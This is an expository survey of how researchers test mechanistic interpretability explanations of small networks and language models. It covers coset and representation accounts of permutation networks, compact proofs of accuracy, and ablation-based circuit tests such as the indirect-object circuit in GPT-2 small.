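Stander and colleagues examined every neuron in 128 networks trained on permutations of five items (S₅) and 100 trained on permutations of six. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's values. More than 99.2% of neurons showed some concentration on cosets, and most were almost perfectly constant within each coset. Removing the neurons without this pattern left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 S₅ networks.

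They also made changes for which the coset account predicts specific results. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution should ruin the cancellation, and accuracy fell to 0%, while reversing both should preserve it, and accuracy stayed at 100%. The most distinctive change replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, which detects nonzero totals of either sign. The loss fell even though the network had never trained with that function, an improvement that nothing in the representation account predicts.

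### Why both accounts looked confirmed

The answers to the 25 questions, written as a grid of ones and zeros, form the permutation matrix of the combined permutation. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) explain in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that the standard representation is this matrix with one constant direction removed. Suitable weighted sums of coset neurons therefore give the matrices that Chughtai and colleagues recovered, even if the network never multiplied two matrices.

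The accounts also predict the same logits, because the trace in the standard representation is one less than the number of items that *c* and the combined permutation send to the same position. A network that counts matching positions will therefore produce the logits that representation theory predicts. The ablations can't distinguish the accounts either, because removing the matrices also removes the answers to the 25 questions.

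Stander and colleagues argued more generally that functions that are constant on cosets concentrate on particular representations. They found no evidence of matrix multiplication except for the even-or-odd representation, where the matrices are single numbers. Chughtai and colleagues had good evidence about what information the network contains, but much weaker evidence about how the network computes it.

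After the coset account, Wu and colleagues found that the representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors stored in the weights, a structure overlooked in both earlier studies. They present their account as a step towards unifying the other two, and they also put it to a proof-based test.

### How many explanations pass

A better test can separate two known rivals, but there may be many unknown ones. Méloux and colleagues, whose XOR network contained 85 working circuits, repeated their search in networks of different sizes. As each of the two hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect matches between a candidate algorithm and parts of the network rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from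 ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

These counts come from particular networks and don't prove that a unique explanation is impossible. Training one network to compute several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four gates. However, choosing the simplest circuit did not narrow the explanations to one. Méloux and colleagues suggest either accepting any explanation that allows prediction and control, or imposing stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the components it leaves out.

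### A description that covers the rivals

McCracken and colleagues responded to the dispute over addition by describing the networks at a level where the rival explanations agree. They start from the Chinese remainder theorem. Suppose a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder restricts it to 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is in both lists. Each list is a coset, so intersecting a few cosets identifies the answer.

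This can't work exactly with a prime modulus such as 59, which has no factors except 1 and itself. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate cosets instead. At frequency 17, adding 7 to a number moves the clock hand 119 positions, or two full turns plus one position. A neuron at that frequency therefore responds almost equally to 10, 17 and 24. Other frequencies group the numbers differently, and only the right answer is near the centre of the favoured group at every frequency. On this account, the clock and the pizza are two ways of carrying out the same scheme.

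Their theorem that first-layer neurons activate only on approximate cosets is weak evidence by itself, because any neuron that follows a wave satisfies the definition. The evidence that neurons do follow waves comes from experiments on networks with one to four layers. Replacing neurons with fitted waves preserved accuracy over a wide range of training settings, although later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. The scheme also suggests that a composite modulus should make networks favour exact cosets, and networks trained on modulus 66 did favour the frequencies that produce them.

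McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will explain networks trained on any group, and they treat the coset circuits in permutation networks as supporting evidence. Their own experiments cover only modular addition.

### Multiplication in a different order

Whether researchers find waves depends on the order in which they list the numbers. Earlier studies of networks that multiply modulo a prime found energy at all frequencies, which suggested that these networks use a more complicated method than networks that add. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this spread of energy to the order those studies used.

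Modulo 7, the powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and then they repeat. The position of a number in this list, counting from 0, is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying 4 by 5 corresponds to adding their positions, 4 and 5, which gives 9, or 3 modulo 6. The number in position 3 is 6, which is also the remainder when 4 × 5 = 20 is divided by 7. Multiplication modulo 113 likewise becomes addition modulo 112.

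Nguyen trained a transformer with the same architecture as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply modulo 113, then reordered the rows of its embedding by discrete logarithm. Four frequencies stood out where none had before. The number of neurons with more than 85% of their energy at a single frequency rose from 0 to 496 out of 512. The reordering does not change the network, and anyone with the weights can repeat it in seconds. The earlier finding of a dense spectrum was correct for the order used but was not evidence that the network lacked a simple structure.

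The evidence strongly supports the claim that the network uses discrete logarithms, but it is weaker for the claim that the network then adds them with the clock algorithm. Nguyen reports spectra and activation patterns but no ablations, and the clock and pizza algorithms would both produce a few strong frequencies in the embedding.

### Whether abstract explanations are easier to confirm

In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) found that the input weights of small ReLU networks that add modulo 97 followed square waves, which jump between two levels, more closely than cosines. Replacing the learned input weights with ideal cosines gave 99.96% accuracy on unseen pairs, and replacing them with ideal square waves gave 99.92%, so accuracy could not be used to tell which shape the weights had. Although the weights are not cosines, the more abstract claim that each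 neuron favours an approximate coset can still be true, because a square wave is high on much the same numbers as a cosine of the same frequency and phase.

The more abstract explanation is therefore easier to confirm for any single network. If every clock and pizza algorithm carries out the approximate remainder scheme, a network is at least as likely to use the scheme as to use either algorithm, and a researcher can accept the scheme without determining which algorithm the network uses.

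McCracken and colleagues make a less detailed claim about each network so that it can cover all of them. This general claim is harder to confirm, because a single network that generalised without approximate cosets would refute it. The abstract scheme also doesn't provide some of the predictions that a more detailed explanation would. For instance, the pizza formula predicts that a damaged network will first get wrong the sums whose two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle.

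## Proofs: using an explanation to guarantee a model's accuracy

Running a network on every input shows exactly how accurate it is, but most networks have far too many possible inputs. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to reach a similar conclusion with less computation. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, turned this idea into a test of explanations by using them to prove that a network's accuracy is at least some number. The shorter the proof and the closer that number is to the true accuracy, the better the explanation.

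### How a compact proof works

Each proof combines a program with a mathematical argument that the researchers write by hand. The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The argument shows that, whatever the weights are, this number never exceeds the network's true accuracy, so it is a lower bound on that accuracy. The program's calculations make up nearly all of the proof's length, so Gross and colleagues measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

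Two programs can guarantee a lower bound on a network's accuracy without any explanation of how the network works. One always returns 0, which is a valid bound for every network and takes almost no computation. The other, brute force, runs the network on every input and returns the exact accuracy, but takes the most computation. A good explanation should make it possible to write a program that takes far less computation than brute force and still returns a bound close to the true accuracy.

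No explanation accounts for everything in a network, so a compact proof assigns the unexplained parts whichever possible values would do the most harm. Gross and colleagues call this pessimal ablation. If the right answer still scores highest in this worst case, it must also score highest in the real network. Otherwise, the program counts the input as an error, even though the real network may get it right.

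A mistaken explanation can therefore lower the guaranteed accuracy, but it can't make the guarantee false. This makes the result unusually easy to check, because a sceptic can read the argument and rerun the program without considering why the researchers believed the explanation. The argument has a small gap because it assumes exact real numbers, while computers round. Gross and colleagues left the rounding errors to later work.

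### Finding the largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are 64⁴ = 16,777,216 possible sequences. Each network has one layer, a single attention head, no MLP and about 8,300 weights. Their average accuracy is 0.9992.

In these networks, the head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to into the output. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. Given 10, 20, 50, 30, the head attends almost entirely to 50. The hardest sequences are those like 49, 49, 49, 50, where the largest number gets only about 53% of the attention. The order of the numbers has little effect. The last number also influences the output through a direct path that bypasses the head, but this effect is small too.

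The researchers wrote 102 different proof strategies based on this explanation. The table gives averages over the 151 networks for four of them.

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 |
| Cubic | about 2²⁵ | 0.9531 |
| Sub-cubic | about 2²¹ | 0.702 |
| Sub-cubic without the averaging step | about 2²¹ | 0.349 |

The computation needed for the cubic proof grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, whatever the length of the sequence. The proof avoids checking most sequences that mix several different numbers. In the sequence 10, 20, 50, 30, for example, the correct answer is 50. If we ignore order, each number adds its own term to a total for a given wrong answer, and that answer beats 50 only if the total is positive. With one 10 and one 20, the total is halfway between the totals with two 10s and with two 20s. If both of those are negative,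 the mixed one must be too. The program therefore needs to check only sequences made up of the largest number, the last number and at most one other.

This shortcut relies on knowing how the output splits into separate paths through the network. The program also assumes the worst possible order for each set of numbers, which loses little accuracy because order has little effect. It multiplies the weight matrices into five tables once and reuses their entries instead of running the network on each case. The cubic proof needs about four million times fewer operations than brute force and guarantees an accuracy less than five percentage points lower.

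The sub-cubic proof can't check every combination of largest, last and third number. It relies on a number's share of attention depending on its size and hardly at all on the last number in the sequence. Numbers far enough below the largest get so little attention that the program can use the worst case for what the head copies from them, without checking each number. If another number is too close to the largest, the program counts the sequence as an error. It also uses the worst case for the direct path, which has only a weak effect. These steps cut the computation by another factor of 16 but lower the guaranteed accuracy to 0.702.

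About half of that 0.702 comes from an averaging step. Suppose the program has to find the lowest possible sum of two quantities that both depend on the largest number in a sequence. If it minimises them separately, it may use 5 as the largest number for one and 60 for the other, which can't both be true of the same sequence. But if one quantity depends mainly on the largest number, the program can replace it with its average for each largest number, add that to the other quantity before minimising, and assume the worst only about the small remainder. To use this step well, the researchers have to know which quantities barely vary for a given largest number, which they learn from the explanation.

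Some of the proofs treat the table of attention scores as a single pattern that depends only on the size of each number. Among proofs of the same length, the bounds were higher for networks that fit this description better, as one would hope. In one group of proofs, a measure of the fit accounted for 41% of the variation in the bounds. Comparing proofs of different lengths is misleading because shorter proofs use more of the explanation but also discard more detail, which usually lowers their bounds.

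Running the model on every input is feasible for sequences of four numbers, but for sequences of 20 it would take about 2¹⁴⁸ operations, roughly 2⁷⁰ times as many as training GPT-3 took. The cubic proof, which relies on the explanation, took under two minutes to guarantee an average accuracy of at least 88.4% on these longer sequences. The accuracy estimated from samples was about 99.5%.

### Bounding the error of an MLP

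Unlike the networks that find the largest number, the modular-addition networks have an MLP, the part that Nanda and colleagues had left as a black box. Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP works in "pizza" networks that add modulo 59, where it has to double the angle w(a+b)/2.

Most neurons respond mainly to one frequency. Yip and colleagues found that each neuron shifts its input wave by some angle φ and its output wave by almost exactly 2φ, and that the angles of different neurons are spread around the whole circle. With infinitely many evenly spread neurons, their contributions to the score of a candidate answer *c* would add up to an integral:

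∫ ReLU(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c)), with φ running from −π to π

The right-hand side is the score the network needs, apart from the pizza algorithm's extra factor. A real network has a limited number of neurons, so it approximates the integral as a row of rectangles approximates the area under a curve. Each neuron supplies one rectangle. The neuron's angle determines the rectangle's position, and the neuron's weights determine its width.

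This makes it possible to bound the error without running the MLP on any input. The researchers handle the linear half of the ReLU separately. For the other half, the slope of the curve never exceeds 2, so the curve differs from the top of a rectangle by at most twice the distance from the neuron's angle. Adding up these worst cases over all the neurons gives a bound that holds for every *a*, *b* and *c*. Computing it takes time proportional to the number of parameters, whereas brute force has to run all 59² pairs through the MLP.

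Yip and colleagues express the error as a fraction of the integral's average size, and call a bound on this fraction non-vacuous if the bound is below 1. An MLP that contributed nothing would have a relative error of 1, so a bound of 1 or more gives no reason to think the MLP computes the integral. Similarly, a guarantee that a network's accuracy is at least 0 is vacuous, because it is true of every network.

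In the researchers' main network, the bounds for the four key frequencies were between 0.48 and 0.70. The actual errors, found by brute force, were between 0.03 and 0.05, so the bounds are non-vacuous but more than ten times too high. The rectangles overlap in some places and leave gaps in others. These errors partly cancel, but the researchers had no quick way to calculate by how much.

In 100 of the 151 networks, every neuron had the same main frequency in its input and its output, as the explanation requires. The actual error was below 0.1 for 82% of the key frequencies in those 100 networks, and the median bound for these frequencies was 0.40. A naive bound already gives 0.85, so the improvement from 0.85 to 0.40 is a better measure of what the explanation contributes than the bound being below 1. These bounds cover only the error in the MLP's calculation, so they don't guarantee the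 accuracy of the whole network.

Analysing the MLP also explained why the main network's logits unexpectedly fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with 98% of the variance explained compared with 86%. Yip and colleagues traced this to a second, weaker wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This second wave favours the right answer most strongly when the two numbers lie nearly opposite each other on the circle, where the pizza algorithm is weakest.

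### Judging rival explanations by their bounds

Wu and colleagues used compact proofs to compare explanations of the networks that combine permutations of five items. Their program works as follows:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. For each pair of permutations, it calculates a lower limit on the lead that the right answer has over every wrong answer in the idealised network.
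3. It calculates an upper limit on how much of that lead could disappear in the real network, given the differences between the two sets of weights.
4. It counts the pairs for which the lead is larger than the possible loss.

For example, if the right answer leads by 10 and the real network can reduce the lead by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer.

In their own explanation, the network's matrices permute a small set of vectors. This gives the idealised network a symmetry that makes the lead identical for all 14,400 pairs, so the program has to run that network only once. They tested 100 networks. The program took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for brute force, and guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4%, when the true accuracy was 100%. The guarantee was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for the other half.

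Wu and colleagues inspected the networks with poor bounds and found that many differed from the explanation in one of two ways, for instance by lacking some of the neurons it requires. Among the 55 networks with neither fault, the average guaranteed accuracy was 91.7%. All 100 networks had the properties that the two earlier explanations described, so checking for those properties would not have distinguished the networks with these faults from the rest.

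The coset explanation of Stander and colleagues gave an accuracy bound of 0% for every network. It doesn't specify which values each neuron assigns to the cosets or exactly how the output weights use the result. The program had to use the worst case for everything unspecified, which made the possible loss far larger than the lead.

A bound of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, because the bound also depends on how well someone translates the informal explanation into a program. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been stronger than necessary, and they were translating a rival's explanation as well as their own. A high bound is much better evidence, because it proves that the real network stays close enough to the idealised one to give the same answers. However, a different explanation might give an equally high bound.

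They also repeated the interventions that Stander and colleagues had used to support the coset explanation, this time on a network where that explanation can't hold. The results went in the same direction, so those interventions support the coset explanation less than they first appeared to.

### Why small errors ruin the bounds

All of these networks have a single layer or a single hidden layer. The main obstacle to going further is what Gross and colleagues call compounding structureless errors. The part of a network that the explanation leaves out often looks like noise. Its effects are small in practice because they mostly cancel out, but the researchers can't prove this, so their program has to treat them as all pushing in the same harmful direction.

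Suppose 10,000 unexplained terms each change a logit by 0.001. The total change is typically about 0.1 if their signs are random, and 10 in the worst case. A right answer that leads by 1 would be safe in the real network, but the program would have to count it as an error because it must allow for the worst case.

Gross and colleagues ran into this even in their one-layer networks, where the table of attention scores is a product of several weight matrices. When they multiplied the matrices first and then approximated the resulting table by a single pattern, the error was small. They also tried approximating each matrix separately, which would have taken less computation. But the worst-case combination of the leftover parts gave an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee trivial.

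Gross and colleagues regard poor bounds as a sign of gaps in understanding, and the networks that Wu and colleagues failed to explain support this. But Gross and colleagues also suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why the noise cancels. If so, a large model could have a vacuous bound even when researchers understand everything about it that can be understood. The test would then no longer distinguish good explanations from bad ones for large models, where it is most needed.

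### Attempts on larger models

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider compact proofs a promising way to evaluate any kind of mechanistic explanation, but wrote in 2025 that nobody knew how to scale them to much larger models and still get informative bounds. They cite a forthcoming project that fine-tunes networks to match interpretations of them. Fine-tuning might reduce what the interpretation leaves unexplained, although the guarantee would then apply to the modified network, not the original.

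Gross and colleagues wrote their proofs by hand for one particular task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a procedure that could in principle produce a proof for any model. It uses a crosscoder, a small network that rewrites the activations of many layers at once as a sum of a few entries from a learned dictionary of features. The proof then follows the error from layer to layer:

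error after this layer ≤ K × error after the previous layer + new error at this layer

K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K were 2 in each of ten layers, an error in the first layer's input could grow about a thousandfold.

The researchers applied this to a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple English stories and is thousands of times larger than the networks Gross and colleagues studied. They obtained a non-vacuous bound within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model. They worked out the error from interacting features explicitly only for MLP layers, not for attention or normalisation.

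Part of the new error at each layer arises because several features act on the same neuron, so their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature accounts for about 30% of the total feature input to a neuron. A training penalty raised this share to 60% and barely reduced how well the crosscoder reproduced the activations. At one penalty setting, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the performance that all the features preserved, up from 10% without the penalty. The error should be easier to bound when features interact less, but the penalty has not yet led to a useful guarantee for the whole model.

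### Estimates in place of proofs

Gross and colleagues also suggested giving up worst-case guarantees and estimating what typically happens instead. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center have developed this idea furthest. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output from its weights, without running any inputs through it.

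Their method tracks the distribution of activations instead of individual activations. For example, if a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, the average output of its ReLU is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40, which can be calculated without samples. For a whole layer, the program tracks the means, how pairs of neurons vary together and, if more accuracy is required, higher-order cumulants, which measure departures from a bell curve. It leaves out most cumulants beyond a chosen order. A proof would have to allow for the largest error these omissions could cause, but the estimate treats them as negligible.

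Wu, Lecomte and colleagues proved that this works on average for wide networks with random weights, a fixed number of layers and polynomial activation functions. When the required error is small enough, their method needs less computation than sampling, by a factor proportional to the network's width. They tested the method on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. With four hidden layers (about 330,000 weights at that width), it was more accurate than sampling for the same amount of computation over a very wide range of budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was greatest for rare outcomes, which random samples seldom include.

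These networks had random weights and random inputs. The researchers also used the method to train networks, but the task in their demonstration was to imitate a random network. It is unclear how well the method would work on a model trained on real data. Training creates the kind of structure that interpretability researchers look for, and an estimate that treats the untracked relationships between neurons as negligible could miss that structure.

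An estimate is also harder to check than a proof. A compact proof gives a guarantee for one particular network, even if the explanation behind it is wrong. The theorem of Wu, Lecomte and colleagues limits the average error over many random networks, so a sceptic would also need a reason to believe that the network in question is typical. The sceptic can check estimates of common outcomes against a sample. But directly checking an estimate of a one-in-a-billion failure takes billions of runs, and avoiding those runs is the main reason to use an estimate.

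## Ablation tests for circuits in language models

Researchers do not yet have a useful accuracy guarantee for a whole language model, so they test proposed circuits by ablating components on a sample of prompts. This is a weaker check than the ones available for modular addition, because it covers only some of the inputs and compares the circuit with the model instead of with a correct answer. The result may also hold only for prompts like the ones researchers wrote for the task they chose.

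### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is the circuit for indirect-object identification in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used prompts made from 15 templates with random names, places and objects, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Across 100,000 prompts, the logit of the right name (Mary in this example) was 3.56 higher on average than that of the wrong name, and it was higher in 99.3% of prompts.

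The researchers traced the circuit backwards from the output. They replaced a head's output with its output on a prompt with different names, but only along the direct paths to the logits, and noted which heads changed the answer. Then they looked in the same way for the heads that influence those heads. They ended up with 26 heads in seven classes. Three classes do most of the work:

- Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and signal that the name has appeared before.
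- S-inhibition heads carry this signal to the end of the prompt, where it steers attention away from "John" (S stands for the subject of the sentence).
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

Two more classes help detect the repetition. Another lowers the score of the right name, and the last is made up of backup name movers, which take over if the ordinary ones stop working.

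Wang and colleagues also tested some of these roles separately. If name movers copy whatever they attend to, passing a name through their weights should give back the same name. It was among the top five logits for more than 95% of names, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The circuit also implies that repeating both names should confuse the model. When they added a sentence mentioning Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. An extra sentence about John had no such effect. The researchers acknowledge that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

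The account covers only attention heads. Wang and colleagues left the MLPs intact in their tests, although the model can't do the task when all the MLPs after the first layer are ablated.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

To test the circuit, Wang and colleagues mean-ablated everything outside it. They took the averages from prompts with three unrelated names, because every original prompt repeats a name and averaging over those prompts would have preserved that information.

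Write F(C) for the average logit difference when only the circuit C is left intact, F(M) for that of the whole model, and M∖K for the model with a set of heads K ablated. The first criterion is faithfulness, which requires this gap to be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's 3.56.

A circuit can be faithful and still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit that contains only one of them reproduces the model's output perfectly. Wang and colleagues therefore added a second criterion, completeness. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should also be small:

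|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)|

The circuit and the model should therefore respond similarly to the same ablation. In the example, ablating the known route removes the whole circuit, but the model still answers correctly, so the gap between them is large.

The third criterion, minimality, rules out unnecessary heads. For every head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K for which this difference is large:

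|F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|

The set K is there because of heads like the backup name movers, which appear useless until the ordinary name movers are gone.

When Wang and colleagues ablated all the name movers in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5% because eight backup heads took over. Completeness was hard to test because the circuit's 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. The gap was small for random subsets and for whole classes of heads. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the largest gap by adding heads one at a time, they found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's entire logit difference. The circuit is therefore incomplete by their own standard. Every head passed the minimality test, although some contributed only about 1% of the original logit difference.

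Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler circuit, without the backup heads or the heads that lower the right name's score. Its faithfulness gap was 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so it would look better if judged by faithfulness alone, even though tests on random subsets easily showed that it was less complete.

Later papers use the word "completeness" for a different measure. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, and Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, ablate the whole circuit and measure how well the rest of the model does the task. With ∅ for a model in which everything is ablated, Arora and colleagues define:

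faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

completeness = (F(M∖C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A perfect circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness, so a low completeness score is good. The completeness score uses the same comparison that Wang and colleagues make when K is the entire circuit. It would detect the missing second route in the example, but it is easier to pass because it replaces 67 million possible tests with one.

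### How an average can mislead

Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 1 on the first and 7 on the second. The circuit scores 25% and 175%, which average to a perfect 100% even though it doesn't match the model on either prompt.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found that the indirect-object circuit's faithfulness scores varied widely from prompt to prompt. The middle half of the scores spread over as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. Extreme percentages can arise when the full model barely prefers one name, because the score is divided by the model's logit difference, which is then close to zero. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences before dividing. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures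 when they instead calculated a percentage for each prompt and averaged those. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### The choice of ablation

Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation test. These include whether to ablate components or the connections between them, what to replace them with, and whether to ablate at every token position or only some. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each used a different combination.

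The indirect-object circuit's score ranged from below 0% to above 100%, depending on how the ablation was done. The original score of 87% came from mean ablation of heads at specific token positions. Ablating connections instead of heads gave much higher scores, while ablating at every position, or using resampling instead of mean ablation, gave lower ones. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular positions, so the test closest to their hypothesis ablates connections at those positions. That test gave a median score well above 100%, meaning the isolated circuit favours the right name more strongly than the full model does.

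Different ablations test different claims, so there is often no single correct choice. Suppose the task is to predict which of the names in a prompt comes next. Zero ablation removes the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the components that work this out. Mean ablation over similar prompts leaves this information in place, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless the researchers also describe the ablation. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for circuit research, runs several kinds of ablation and reports a score for each.

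A looser test can also make a circuit look far better than it is. Researchers often specify a circuit as a list of connections but then test it with all of its components' outgoing connections intact. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, this inflates accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the listed connections.

### The choice of prompts

Most methods for finding circuits average over a set of prompts and return one circuit, assuming that the model handles all of the prompts in the same way. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested what happens when this is false, using two tasks in the 8-billion-parameter model Llama 3.1, addition and remembering which object is in which box. The addition circuit scored 0.92 for faithfulness on addition and −0.17 on boxes, while the box circuit scored 0.60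 on boxes and 0.12 on addition. Running the same method on an equal mixture of both kinds of prompt produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes. Almost all of its connections came from one or both of the separate circuits, so it combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its faithfulness scores.

Even within a single task, a circuit found on one variant may not work on another. Rai and colleagues wrote variants of four common tasks, for example with three people instead of two, or with the sentence in the passive. They compared 136 pairs of variants in three models. Both circuits worked on each other's variant in only 43 pairs, while only one did in 86 pairs and neither did in seven. In one model, a circuit found on prompts about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on such prompts but 0.27 on prompts about the eighth.

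*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reports the opposite mistake, which is to treat one mechanism as several. The researchers gave five models sequences of tokens to copy and looked for separate circuits for rare and common tokens. The 75 circuits they found had different connections but were largely interchangeable. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most of the token groups were enough to reach at least 99% of the circuits' performance. As a control, the researchers trained small networks to follow two different rules, and the same tests detected the difference. Researchers therefore can't count a model's mechanisms by counting its circuits, because one circuit can contain two mechanisms and different circuits can carry out the same one.

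### Statistical tests of six circuits

Without a standard of comparison, it is hard to say whether 87% is a good score. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), Shi and colleagues turned the criteria into three statistical tests with a definite pass or fail:

- Equivalence: the circuit should do better than the model on about half of the prompts and worse on the other half.
- Independence: once the circuit is ablated, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model.
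- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, the researchers added random paths to the circuit.

The tests covered six published circuits. Two came from small transformers that researchers had compiled from programs, so the right circuit was known. The other four were for identifying indirect objects, continuing a repeated sequence (induction), naming the next argument in a Python docstring, and completing a phrase like "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year.

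| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Later year | fail | fail | fail |

Only the last two circuits come from GPT-2 small; the rest come from smaller networks. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half in the later-year circuit, without reducing faithfulness. This is compatible with the minimality result of Wang and colleagues. They tested heads instead of connections, and for each head they could choose the set K that made it look most important.

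A circuit that fails these tests can still be useful. Both GPT-2 circuits were more faithful than random circuits with 90% as many connections as the whole model, so they clearly pick out something important. The equivalence test is also peculiar, because a circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails it, while one that scores 25% on half of the prompts and 175% on the other half passes. For equivalence and independence, a pass means only that the test did not detect a difference, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would miss one.

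### Components that back each other up

The two-route example shows why ablating one component at a time can miss part of a circuit. Chen and colleagues describe three ways components can combine. In an AND arrangement, a later component needs all of its inputs; in an OR arrangement, any one input is enough; and in an additive arrangement, each input contributes a share.

The usual test is a resampling ablation of one component in a run on a normal prompt. The reverse test runs an altered prompt and restores one activation from the normal one. With two inputs, the results are:

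| Arrangement | Replace one input in the normal run | Restore one input in the altered run |
|---|---|---|
| AND | the effect disappears | nothing changes |
| OR | nothing changes | the effect returns |
| Additive | part of the effect disappears | part of the effect returns |

The usual test therefore misses OR arrangements, and the reverse test misses AND arrangements. Some methods test connections one at a time, leaving out those already rejected. They keep only one input of an OR arrangement, and the order of testing determines which. This may be one reason repeated searches for a circuit return different results. Favoring small circuits makes the problem worse, because a faithful circuit needs only one input from each OR arrangement and the backups seem unnecessary.

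Chen and colleagues ran both tests on GPT-2 small. They classified connections found only by the usual test as AND, those found only by the reverse test as OR, and those found by both as additive. This classification works only if the two tests find similar numbers of connections; otherwise, many additive connections are misclassified. In the indirect-object circuit, the inputs to OR arrangements nearly always came from heads with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

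Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing circuits of the same size found by the usual test alone. Repeated searches for them also gave more consistent results. But the combined circuits were no more faithful, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show directly that they are better.

### Circuits made of single neurons

Many researchers build circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) because attention heads and neurons are often hard to interpret. An SAE is a separately trained network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few dictionary entries. Arora and colleagues found that circuits of ordinary MLP neurons can be as small as circuits of SAE features.

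Arora and colleagues studied subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, for example whether "are" or "is" should follow "The parents". About 200 neurons were enough to bring faithfulness close to its ideal value of 1 and completeness close to its ideal value of 0. Neurons had looked worse in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP, after its second matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits built from those outputs were about 100 times larger. Arora and colleagues also used a better method to estimate each neuron's importance. It treats the model's nonlinear steps as linear around a given prompt, so one backward pass gives estimates for all the neurons. They measured the final scores by ablation in the unmodified model.

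These impressive scores come from only four sets of sentences built from simple templates, with 40 test pairs in each. They also show only which neurons matter. When the researchers tested the connections between neurons as well, they needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness.

In a separate case study, they asked the chat version of the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Their method picked out 257 neurons. They selected 23 of these by hand and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or suppressing a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for instance, made the model name the capital of another state. Neither change to the "state" group altered the top answer, although the group was supposed to represent a step in the reasoning.

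An outsider can check neuron circuits more easily than SAE circuits in one respect, because neurons are part of the model and no second network adds errors. But Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Networks with a known circuit

All of these tests compare a circuit with a model whose real mechanism is unknown. To check whether a method recovers the right circuit, researchers need a network whose mechanism they already know.

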